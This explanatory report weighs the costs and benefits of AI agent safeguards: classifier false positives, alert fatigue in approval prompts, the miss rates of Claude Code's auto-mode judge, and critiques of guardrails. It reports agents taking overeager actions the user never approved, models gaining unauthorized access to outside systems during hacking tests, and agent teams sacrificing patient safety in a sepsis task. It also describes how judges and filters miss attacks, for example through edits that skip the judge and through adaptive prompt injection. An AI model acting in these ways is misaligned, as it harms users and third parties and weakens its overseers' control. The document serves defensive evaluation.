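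A detector may do this much damage because its false positives accumulate over a task. If a task requires five tool results and fails when the detector blocks any one of them, a false positive rate of about 10% per result would be enough to make 40% of tasks fail. A detector that is 90% accurate on harmless text would therefore be a poor choice for that agent.

Anthropic's September tests included harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in seven languages, and harmful requests on the same subjects. The tests compared Fable 5.1 alone with the version on Anthropic's website, which has a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that includes safety guidance. Neither version had the additional classifiers. The system prompt raised the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%, and raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%.

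On these requests, the system prompt prevented 4.86 more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and caused 0.34 more refusals per 100 harmless ones. It would therefore prevent more harmful answers than it would add refusals of harmless requests if at least 6.5% of requests like these were harmful. Below that, the added refusals would outnumber the harmful answers prevented, but the prompt could still be worth having if a harmful answer was much worse than a refusal. Everyday requests are less sensitive than those in the test, so the model would probably refuse fewer of them.

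The same comparison was less favorable for Claude Sonnet 5. Its website version handled harmful requests safely in 2.53 more cases per 100 and refused 0.95 more harmless requests per 100. That is a gain of fewer than three points of safety for each point of unnecessary refusals, compared with about 14 for Fable 5.1. The usefulness lost to a safeguard, like its catch rate, depends on the model it surrounds.

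### Delay and tokens

A false positive affects only the actions that a safeguard wrongly blocks, but a check can slow down every action. This delay belongs with the running costs, R, in the formula for marginal value. A few extra seconds often don't matter when an agent works overnight. But if a person is waiting for the result, a five-second check on each of 100 actions adds more than eight minutes to the wait.

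A two-stage check, like the one in Anthropic's coding judge, reduces this delay. If the quick check takes t₁ seconds, the slow one takes t₂ seconds and a share e of actions goes on to the slow check, the average delay is

t₁ + e·t₂

If a quick check takes 0.3 seconds and sends 5% of actions to a slower check that takes five seconds, the average delay is 0.55 seconds per action, which would add 55 seconds to the 100-action task. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for its cybersecurity classifiers, in which a probe checks the model's internal activity on all traffic and a separate language model examines only what the probe flags. This saves time, but an attack that the quick check misses never reaches the slower one.

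The number of extra tokens is a poor guide to delay. In *The Price of Safety*, the reranker increased token use by only 3.0% but made ten additional model calls for each question. The user waits for all ten if they run one after another, but only for the slowest if they run at the same time. The study reported tokens instead of time because the model provider's limits would have distorted the timings, so a team has to measure the delay in its own system.

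Token costs did add up almost exactly in that study. The anomaly detector added 1.5%, the reranker added 3.0%, and the stack added 4.5%. Both safeguards used the same small model as the agent. A safeguard that runs on a more expensive model could cost much more, even if it reads just as little text.

### Pricing a false positive

In the formula for marginal value, k is the average cost of a false block. A team can estimate k by listing the possible outcomes of a false block, multiplying each outcome's cost by its probability, and adding the results. The table shows this calculation for the software team, using invented figures.

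| What happens after a false block | Share of false blocks | Cost each | Contribution to k |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent finds another way | 97% | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| The task fails and an engineer redoes it | 2.95% | $40 | $1.18 |
| An engineer switches off the stack | 0.05% | $1,000 | $0.50 |

A false block costs about $1.73 on average. If the new classifier wrongly blocks 10,000 actions a year, that comes to about $17,300. A team that assumed every false block led to a five-cent retry would estimate $500. Retries make up 97% of the outcomes in this example but only about 3% of the cost, so a team should spend most of its effort estimating how often tasks fail and how often people turn off their protection.

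The $1,000 in the last row is the loss that the stack would have prevented while it was off. An engineer who can switch off the new classifier by itself loses only the protection it adds. If the engineer can stop its false positives only by disabling every safeguard, the team also loses the protection it had before installing the classifier. The new classifier could then increase total harm even though it stops some attacks.

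A safeguard can also drive people away without blocking anything. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests because the retention rule would have exposed its private questions. For a company that sells an agent, losing one such customer may cost more than thousands of retries.

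How a safeguard responds to a suspicious request can matter as much as how often it is wrong. On GPQA Diamond, the score was 55.56% when the questions that Fable 5 refused went unanswered, and 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered them. The classifiers made the same mistakes in both cases, so the entire gap came from the substitute answers, which greatly reduced the usefulness lost to each mistake.

The substitute is less useful on work the weaker model does badly. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Fable 5's agent passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole gap. The program recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so a user who doesn't check the log might blame Fable 5 for a poor result.

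A fallback can also affect security, since Opus 4.8 was much easier to attack than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's coding tests. A separate prompt injection benchmark showed no such difference. One of 1,653 attempts succeeded when a request went to a fallback model, compared with four of 5,471 when Fable 5.1 answered directly.

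## How added alerts and approval prompts wear out human attention

Many safeguards depend on a person to act. An intrusion detector raises an alarm for an analyst, and a coding agent asks its user to approve a command. People have limited attention, so each new alarm or prompt can make them less likely to act on the others. This effect is called alert fatigue. It counts toward S in the formula for marginal value because adding one safeguard can weaken the others.

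Suppose a reviewer sees M harmful requests a year and stops a share h of them. A new safeguard sends the reviewer more requests, of which J are harmful, and the extra volume lowers the share to h′. The number of harmful requests the reviewer stops changes by

J·h′ − M·(h − h′)

J·h′ is the number of newly flagged requests that the reviewer stops. M·(h − h′) is the number of other harmful requests that the reviewer would have stopped before but now approves. If M is 20, J is 4 and the share of harmful requests that the reviewer stops falls from 50% to 40%, the reviewer stops 1.6 of the new requests but two fewer of the others. The reviewer therefore stops less harm than before, even though the new safeguard correctly flagged all four requests.

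### Reminders in doctors' offices

Medical software records how clinicians respond to each alert, so researchers can compare responses at different alert volumes. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013 (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and about 326,000 warnings about allergies and drug interactions.

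Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference.

A 30% decline is large enough to make an extra reminder counterproductive. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. With one more, the number accepted per visit would fall to about 92% of its previous level (4.2 × 0.7 / 3.2). An extra reminder would increase the number accepted only for clinicians who had been receiving fewer than about 2.3 per visit.

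This calculation assumes that the extra reminders cause the decline. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians who already received different numbers of reminders, so other differences between the clinicians might explain some of the decline. In one result, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, not fewer. A clinician may also be right to dismiss a reminder, so lower acceptance doesn't always mean worse care.

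The study found no sign that clinicians grew used to an alert, since acceptance of six new reminders did not fall over time. However, an earlier study of a different alert found that acceptance fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Timing also matters. Participants in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason.

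### Alarms in security operations centers

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who work in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Interviewees said that most of these alarms are "benign triggers", in which a rule detects exactly what it should but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a product called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts could not turn off the rule, because it might also catch a real attack.

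Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of credit card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool found the attackers' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also disabled the tool's ability to delete malware automatically. The researchers say security teams commonly disable such features because false alarms make them reluctant to let a tool act on its own. If so, false alarms can lead people to turn off a safeguard's ability to block attacks, as well as wear out their attention.

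Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 119 publications. They describe how analysts cope with a constant flow of unhelpful alerts by suppressing whole categories, skimming for the most severe ones and relying too heavily on the tools' severity scores. An attack that a tool rates as minor may then go unnoticed. Few of the reviewed studies had tested a remedy in a working center.

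### How Claude Code's users handled approval prompts

Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. That rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them if only 1% were harmful.

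Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and the user makes only one decision for many actions. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different design, so greater attention may not explain the whole difference.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that in most products, the prompt to approve a command shows only the raw command on a single line. If that command runs a script, the user cannot tell from the prompt what the script will do.

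Many users had found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything. Depending on whether these percentages refer to all users or only to those who wrote a rule, either nearly all or about half of the rule-writers wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

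*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links problems with user review to the damage described in 105 of 290 reports about agents and file systems. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt had not told the user enough about what the command would do. Some reports had both problems.

Even careful developers often pay little attention to approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often, perhaps because people who use agents heavily hear of more incidents and see more prompts. Warning people about the risks may not be enough to make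 them read the prompts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, found that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure. A tool that treats them as a preference could make matters worse, because it might stop asking after several approvals and act on a decision that nobody had really made.

### The judge that replaced most prompts

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to replace most of the prompts with its two-stage model judge. The quick check has instructions to block when in doubt, and the slow check reconsiders the flagged actions. Anthropic tested the quick check alone and then both checks together:

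| | Ordinary actions blocked, of 10,000 | Real overeager actions missed, of 52 | Artificial data thefts missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then slow check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary actions came from Anthropic employees' work, and in the overeager ones the agent went beyond what its user wanted. The slow check adds value by releasing harmless actions, but it also releases some harmful ones.

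Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 10,000 actions, the slow check prevents about 810 false blocks and lets about one more overeager action through. The check is worth having if each extra missed action causes less damage than about 780 false blocks, or roughly $1,350 at the software team's estimated cost of $1.73 per false block. This threshold is very uncertain because the increase in misses comes from only about five of the 52 test cases.

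In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the judge's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

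Auto mode also ignores users' broadest allow rules, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the judge. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November.

### Why an outside test found 81% misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as a user asking the agent to cancel "my stale job" on a computing cluster where other people have jobs with similar names. A language model checked each action against a fixed policy on which jobs the agent could touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe ones (a miss rate of 81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (a false positive rate of 19.8%).

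Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from edits inside the project folder, which skip the judge. In the simulation, some of the files in that folder controlled the jobs and stored data. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting data, it often edited one of these files instead. Such edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. They would matter less in a project whose files contain only code.

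The judge also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did review (70.3%). These were hard cases because the test placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The judge does not see what the agent's tools return, so it often could not tell who owned a job.

Ji and colleagues warn that their figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. The 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's figures came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues' test concentrated on the boundary of what the user had allowed. A team whose engineers often give vague instructions on shared systems can expect a miss rate above 17%, but perhaps not as high as 81%.

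The test also compared the agent's performance on complete tasks with auto mode on and off. The agent finished 32.8% safely with it on and 29.7% with it off, a difference of about four tasks in 128. It attempted each task only once in each mode, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

More generally, a judge or a person who sees only a command cannot always tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files. The command runs whatever the project's own settings specify, so in one project it deletes only those files, but in another it also deletes the source code.

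In tests on 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the agent needed no approval. The judge in auto mode was a model from a company other than Anthropic, and the agent without approval ran in different software, so these figures are only a rough guide to Anthropic's product.

### People and the judge on the same commands

The best evidence on whether human review adds anything to the judge comes from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, published in August 2026. The testers did coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it caused no damage. Anthropic also ran the judge on the same commands.

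Testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the judge blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of them stopped, which makes it possible to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The judge alone blocked 937 commands and the testers alone blocked 143. Together they would block 943, which is 76 percentage points more than the testers alone. Human review therefore adds 13.6 points if there is no other safeguard, but only 0.6 points if the judge is already in place.

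The testers caught six of the judge's 116 misses, or about 5%. If their misses had been independent of the judge's, they would have caught about 16. The commands the judge missed may have looked more ordinary to people too. Anthropic did not say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one or two unusual ones could have greatly affected the overlap.

A gain of 0.6 points may be worth less than the review time it requires. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a person spends five seconds on each prompt. Stopping one more dangerous command would then take about 175,000 prompts and 240 hours of review. At $100 an hour, that is $24,000, which is too much to spend on preventing most mistakes but less than the loss of an important database might cost.

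The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% of those that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The judge's rate did not change. If extra prompts caused a similar decline in a reviewer who sees 20 harmful requests a year, the reviewer would stop 2.4 fewer of them. At the 5% rate, a new safeguard would have to send the reviewer another 48 harmful requests a year to make up for the loss.

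But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who clicked through prompts fastest may also have been the most likely to reach 50 of them. Anthropic did not report choosing the position of the dangerous command at random. If the position was not random, fatigue may explain only part of the decline.

The study has other limits. The testers may have been careless because they were not protecting their own work, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was testing its own product and did not report how often the testers or the judge blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. These limits probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a judge should do well when the text reveals the danger. An engineer who knows which jobs belong to colleagues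 might catch many of the mistakes that the judge missed in the test by Ji and colleagues.

### When people did as well as a model

People performed much better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or rejected every action, and another relied on a model's review. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule allowed the action, required the agent to ask first, or prohibited it.

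Compared with the group with rules, the people who reviewed every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the excessive actions, and the model blocked 14.5 points more. Human review's lead of about 5.6 points over the model is small enough to be due to chance.

The short session probably helped, since nobody had to answer 50 prompts. Participants also had good reason to stay alert, because more than a third of the actions were excessive. In Anthropic's study, a tester might see dozens of harmless commands before the dangerous one. The results are compatible if people review well in short sessions where problems are common, and badly in long sessions where problems are rare.

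But fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 and still blocked fewer of the excessive actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The safety systems may also have flagged more minor problems in auto mode, which would lower auto mode's percentage even if serious harm were equally common in both.

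### Measuring an improvement to the judge

A team that already has a judge may gain more from improving it than from adding human review. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic improved the judge, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether code is going to a public or private repository and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

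Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

This directly measures what a change adds. It includes the attacks that the old version caught but the new one missed, which a count of additional catches would leave out. If 12 of 100 attacks originally got through, catching half of them would stop six, and missing 2% of the other 88 would let almost two through. The net gain would be about four attacks per 100, close to the reported five.

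The unseen attacks make it unlikely that Anthropic had merely taught the judge to recognize Apollo's examples. But the overall drop to 7% includes attacks Anthropic had studied, and the company did not report whether false positives increased. The result also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the new version.

### Where a human check is still worth its cost

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. The case for this review depends on how much a mistake would cost and how often the person has to check. The table compares two kinds of prompt for the software team, assuming the judge has already approved the action. All the figures are invented, including the $100 an hour for an engineer's time.

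| | Production database change | Routine command |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that the approved action is harmful | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Average loss | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Share of harmful actions the reviewer stops | 50% | 5% |
| Expected loss prevented per check | $50 | $0.002 |
| Cost of the reviewer's time | $8 | $0.14 |

Reviewing the database changes is well worth the cost, but reviewing routine commands costs about 70 times as much as it saves. Routine prompts can also tire the reviewer. If this lowers the catch rate for database changes from 50% to 10%, each database check prevents $10 of expected loss instead of $50. Removing the routine prompts could then increase the total harm the reviewer prevents.

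At some companies that use auto mode, people still check actions that affect others or would be difficult to reverse. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, includes three examples. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every action by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. A manager at Garner Health does not let the judge approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers and did not measure any of the checks.

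A human check is also more useful when the person has information that the judge lacks. A user may know that a colleague still needs a file or that two similarly named databases serve different customers. The prompt should therefore be a question about what the user may know. For example, "Delete the 14 branches that belong to other people?" gives the user a much better chance of noticing a mistake than the deletion command alone.

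Such a prompt may require knowing what a command will do before it takes effect. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system that runs each command in a sandbox, reports the changes to a model judge and reverses them if the judge objects. They tested it on commands that ran a harmful tool and on identical commands that ran a harmless one. With the report, the judge blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. It wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 61.8% without the report.

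The experiment did not include human reviewers, but they face the same problem when they see only a command. Listing the files it will delete would probably help them too, as long as they don't have to read a list for every routine action.

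## False confidence and the charge of security theater

A safeguard can weaken the rest of a stack even if it never interrupts anyone. If the people who run an agent overestimate how much a filter protects them, they may take risks they would otherwise avoid. This harm also belongs in S, the side-effects term.

The security expert Bruce Schneier coined the term "security theater". *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (Glaskowsky, 2008) defines it as measures that make people feel safer without significantly improving security. Mother Jones (2009) quoted one of Schneier's examples, the photo ID check in an office lobby. He wrote that nobody has ever explained how confirming that a visitor has an ID card makes the building more secure.

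Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, conceded that theater is sometimes worthwhile. He had visited a maternity ward where babies wore ankle bracelets that set off an alarm at the door. By his figures, a newborn in the United States had about a 1-in-375,000 chance of being abducted, so he thought the bracelets were mainly meant to reassure mothers. The mothers were more afraid than the risk justified, and a cheap bracelet brought their feelings closer to the facts. Schneier made the same case for tamper-resistant medicine packaging, which a poisoner can pierce with a syringe. He also thought theater can protect a hospital against lawsuits, because feelings influence juries. Still, he thought that most theater costs more than it is worth, and that too much of it makes people feel safer than they are.

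A measure against a rare threat is not necessarily security theater. If a bracelet cost $1 per baby and stopped every abduction, hospitals would spend about $375,000 per abduction prevented, which many people would consider a good use of money. A short deny list can be worth having for the same reason.

The effect of false reassurance also depends on who feels it. A mother who relaxes does not make an abduction any easier, but the engineers who install a filter often decide what the agent may do. If they trust the filter too much, they may give the agent permissions that let it do more damage.

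### Why safeguards accumulate

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley explains why people keep adding security measures and rarely remove any. He starts from the premise that a successful attack proves a system insecure, but no observation can prove it secure, because an attack may still come.

To refute the claim that an agent needs a prompt filter to be secure, someone would have to point to a secure agent without one, but nobody can observe that an agent is secure. If an agent without a filter has run for five years without an incident, a believer in filters can answer that it has only been lucky so far.

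A more modest claim is that a filter improves security. If companies with filters suffered fewer losses than similar companies without them, that would support the claim. But if there were no difference, Herley points out, a believer could still explain the result in three ways:

- The filter is a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks.
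- Attackers are currently using an easier route, and will need the one the filter blocks only if someone closes theirs.
- The attack is too rare for the comparison to detect a difference. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to observe millions of users for several years.

A newly discovered attack can justify adding a measure, but "no possible observation argues one out." Useless measures accumulate, and nobody has a good way to rank them. In Herley's example, someone who followed the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts might have to memorize the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi.

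Even a simple measure can be hard to judge. In the slide deck *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Herley (2016) describes a dispute over whether websites should hide passwords as people type them. Schneier agreed in June 2009 with a proposal to stop hiding them, but wrote a week later that he had probably been wrong.

Herley's logic is sound for claims with no number or deadline. But a team does not have to prove a filter unnecessary before removing it. The marginal value V can be negative even for a filter that has stopped real attacks, if its false positives do more harm than the attacks would have. However, V depends on estimates of future attacks, which are partly guesses. Herley still considers such estimates useful, because real attackers have limited knowledge and changing an attack is "seldom cost-free."

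### A filter that has never caught an attack

Suppose the software team has run a prompt filter for a year, and engineers have checked everything it flagged and found only false positives. There may have been no attacks, the filter may have missed the attacks that arrived, or it may not have been running properly.

A filter, unlike a password rule, leaves a record, and even an empty record puts an upper bound on the filter's value. If real catches occur at random, averaging m a year, the chance of a year with none is e⁻ᵐ. For m = 3 that is about 5%, so after an empty year the team can be fairly confident that the filter catches fewer than three attacks a year on average.

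If each of those attacks would have cost $1,000, the filter prevents at most about $3,000 of losses a year. The team should then remove it if its false positives cost $17,300 a year, the figure calculated earlier for the new classifier. If each attack would have cost $50,000, the limit is about $150,000 a year, so one year without a catch doesn't show whether the filter is worth keeping. After five years without a catch, the limit falls to about $30,000 a year. The actual value could be much lower, since the model might not have followed some of the planted instructions even without the filter. It could rise if attackers start to target the team.

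Herley suggests making such claims testable by stating in advance when a measure should make a visible difference. For this filter, the claim could be that it will stop at least 20 of 50 planted injections that get past the rest of the stack. If it stops fewer, the claim is false. The team can run this test without waiting for a real attack.

A planted attack can also reveal that a safeguard is not running. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic then downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Regularly sending a request that the classifiers should block would probably have exposed the gap much sooner.

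### Schulhoff's case against guardrails

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 prompt injection attacks. He argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that guardrails fail to protect the companies that buy them and probably make those companies overconfident. He sells courses and attack testing, so he has a commercial interest in the debate, as guardrail vendors do.

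His case begins with the number of possible prompts, which he puts at a one followed by a million zeros. Even a guardrail that caught 99% of attacks would leave more variants than anyone could test. But testers can estimate a catch rate from a sample of prompts, just as a pollster does not have to ask every voter. The total also does not show how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, since most of these prompts are gibberish that would not make an agent do anything.

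But a sample is useful only if it resembles the attacks that will come. Schulhoff objects that testers usually test guardrails on stored prompts that people wrote to attack other models. He co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which adaptive attacks defeated defenses that had done well on such tests.

This is the strongest part of Schulhoff's case, but it does not show that guardrails never work. In Anthropic's coding tests, probes stopped most of the attempts on Fable 5.1 that would otherwise have succeeded, but they protected few scenarios from a strong attacker with many tries. Schulhoff is therefore mostly right about attackers who can keep trying, but too pessimistic about those who try once. Anthropic built these safeguards for its own models, so a company that buys a general-purpose guardrail may get worse results.

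Guardrails could still help if they led attackers to give up. Schulhoff says they don't, because people in his live competitions kept going until they got through, even if it took a bit longer. But those people had come to break guardrails and lost little when an attempt failed. A criminal may have to pay for each attempt, lose an account, or find an easier victim. In *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast, Schulhoff limited the claim to someone who is "determined enough." Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for agents, recommends keeping guardrails because they make attacks harder, and adding monitoring to catch what gets through.

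A filter also records attempts. One of Schulhoff's readers compared prompt injection to tricking a person, who will realize what is going on after about three failed tricks. Suppose a filter flags half of an attacker's attempts, and another 5% succeed without being flagged. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a flag comes before the first success is 0.50 / 0.55, or about 91%. Even a filter that is easy to get past can give a useful warning, provided someone reads the flag and acts in time. An attacker who buys the same guardrail and practices on it in private triggers no such warning. Schulhoff agrees that it is valuable to be able to observe what an AI system does.

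Schulhoff explains buyers' overconfidence by describing a typical sale, in an account he calls "somewhat speculative." A vendor uses an automated tool to break a company's model, and the alarmed head of security buys a guardrail that supposedly stops nearly every attack. Because such tools can break any model, the demonstration reveals little about the company's own risk. The account is plausible, but he offers no measurements of what buyers do afterward.

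He would rather companies restrict what an agent can access. A chatbot with no tools and no private data can do little damage, so L is small in the formula for marginal value, and even an excellent guardrail can prevent little harm.

Schulhoff also described CaMeL as a defense that sets an agent's permissions from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. An agent asked to summarize emails would get no permission to send any, so a planted instruction to forward them would fail. He wrote that such an instruction could still succeed when a task requires both reading and sending. On February 10, 2026, he added a note saying he had mischaracterized CaMeL's original implementation and that this attack does not work against it. The correction supports his advice to restrict agents, but makes his general pessimism about defenses less convincing.

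### Which threats the argument fits

Schulhoff wrote about attackers who adapt. The table applies his arguments to the three kinds of threat that a team should estimate separately.

| Argument | Accidents | Unsophisticated attacks | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have endless variants | Does not apply | Mostly does not apply, because the text is fixed | Applies if attempts are cheap |
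| Tests use attacks built for other targets | Does not apply | Matters little, because the real attacks are not built for this target either | Applies |
| Guardrails do not put attackers off | Does not apply | Matters little, because the same text keeps failing | Applies to persistent attackers, less so when failure is costly |
| Buyers become overconfident | Applies, since a filter for injections stops almost no accidents | Applies if old attacks are the only ones tested | Applies |

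Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* calls guardrails "at best a safety net" for known attacks, which fairly describes their value against unsophisticated attackers. For accidents, the main danger may be overconfidence. Most publicly recorded harmful incidents involved no attacker, and a team that considers its agent "guarded" may forget that its filter is designed to detect only attacks.

### When builders grant wider permissions

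People sometimes take more risks when they feel protected, an effect known as risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving less carefully, which canceled out its benefit. Later researchers have disputed the size of the effect.

A team might install a filter and then give its agent access to more systems. This can be sensible, since many teams add safeguards so that they can let an agent do more. It becomes harmful when the safeguard is weaker than the team believes.

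In the software team's example, the existing stack misses 10 of every 100 harmful actions. Suppose each miss costs $10,000 on average. The team believes a new filter will stop 60% of the misses, so they give the agent access to a production database, which doubles the average loss per miss. The table shows the loss per 100 harmful actions.

| Situation | Harmful actions missed | Average loss | Total loss |
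|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the filter | 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Filter works as expected, wider access | 4 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Filter stops only 10% of misses, wider access | 9 | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| Filter stops only 10% of misses, same access | 9 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

The weak filter would have helped slightly if the team had changed nothing else, but combined with the wider access, it leaves the team much worse off than before.

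Nobody appears to have published a comparison of agents' permissions before and after a team installed a guardrail, so how often this happens is unknown. The broad rules that many Claude Code users wrote are poor evidence, since those users may just have wanted fewer prompts.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. They were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards used on Anthropic's released models. Testers normally leave those safeguards off to see what a model can do, so confidence in the isolation may not be why they were off. Still, the isolation made such tests seem safe, and when it failed, those safeguards were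 not in place.

### When reviewers check less

A person who trusts an automated check may also stop looking for what it misses. In a 1999 study by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people performed a simulated flight task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than those without it. Security analysts who rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores may make a similar mistake.

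A wrong belief about a safeguard can also misdirect a search. When Anthropic first looked for cases like its hacking-test accidents, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The scan left out a set of transcripts in which a model also had access, so the company did not discover one of the four incidents, which occurred in January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

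AI agents can also check less when other agents share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the 95% target. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the others at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

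The teams generally gave up more safety. On Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about five on Opus 4.1 and one on Sonnet 4.6. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss patients, and to try to fix the problem if they noticed it. Single agents' average advantage across the five models was 24 points, but it fell to four when Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviors.

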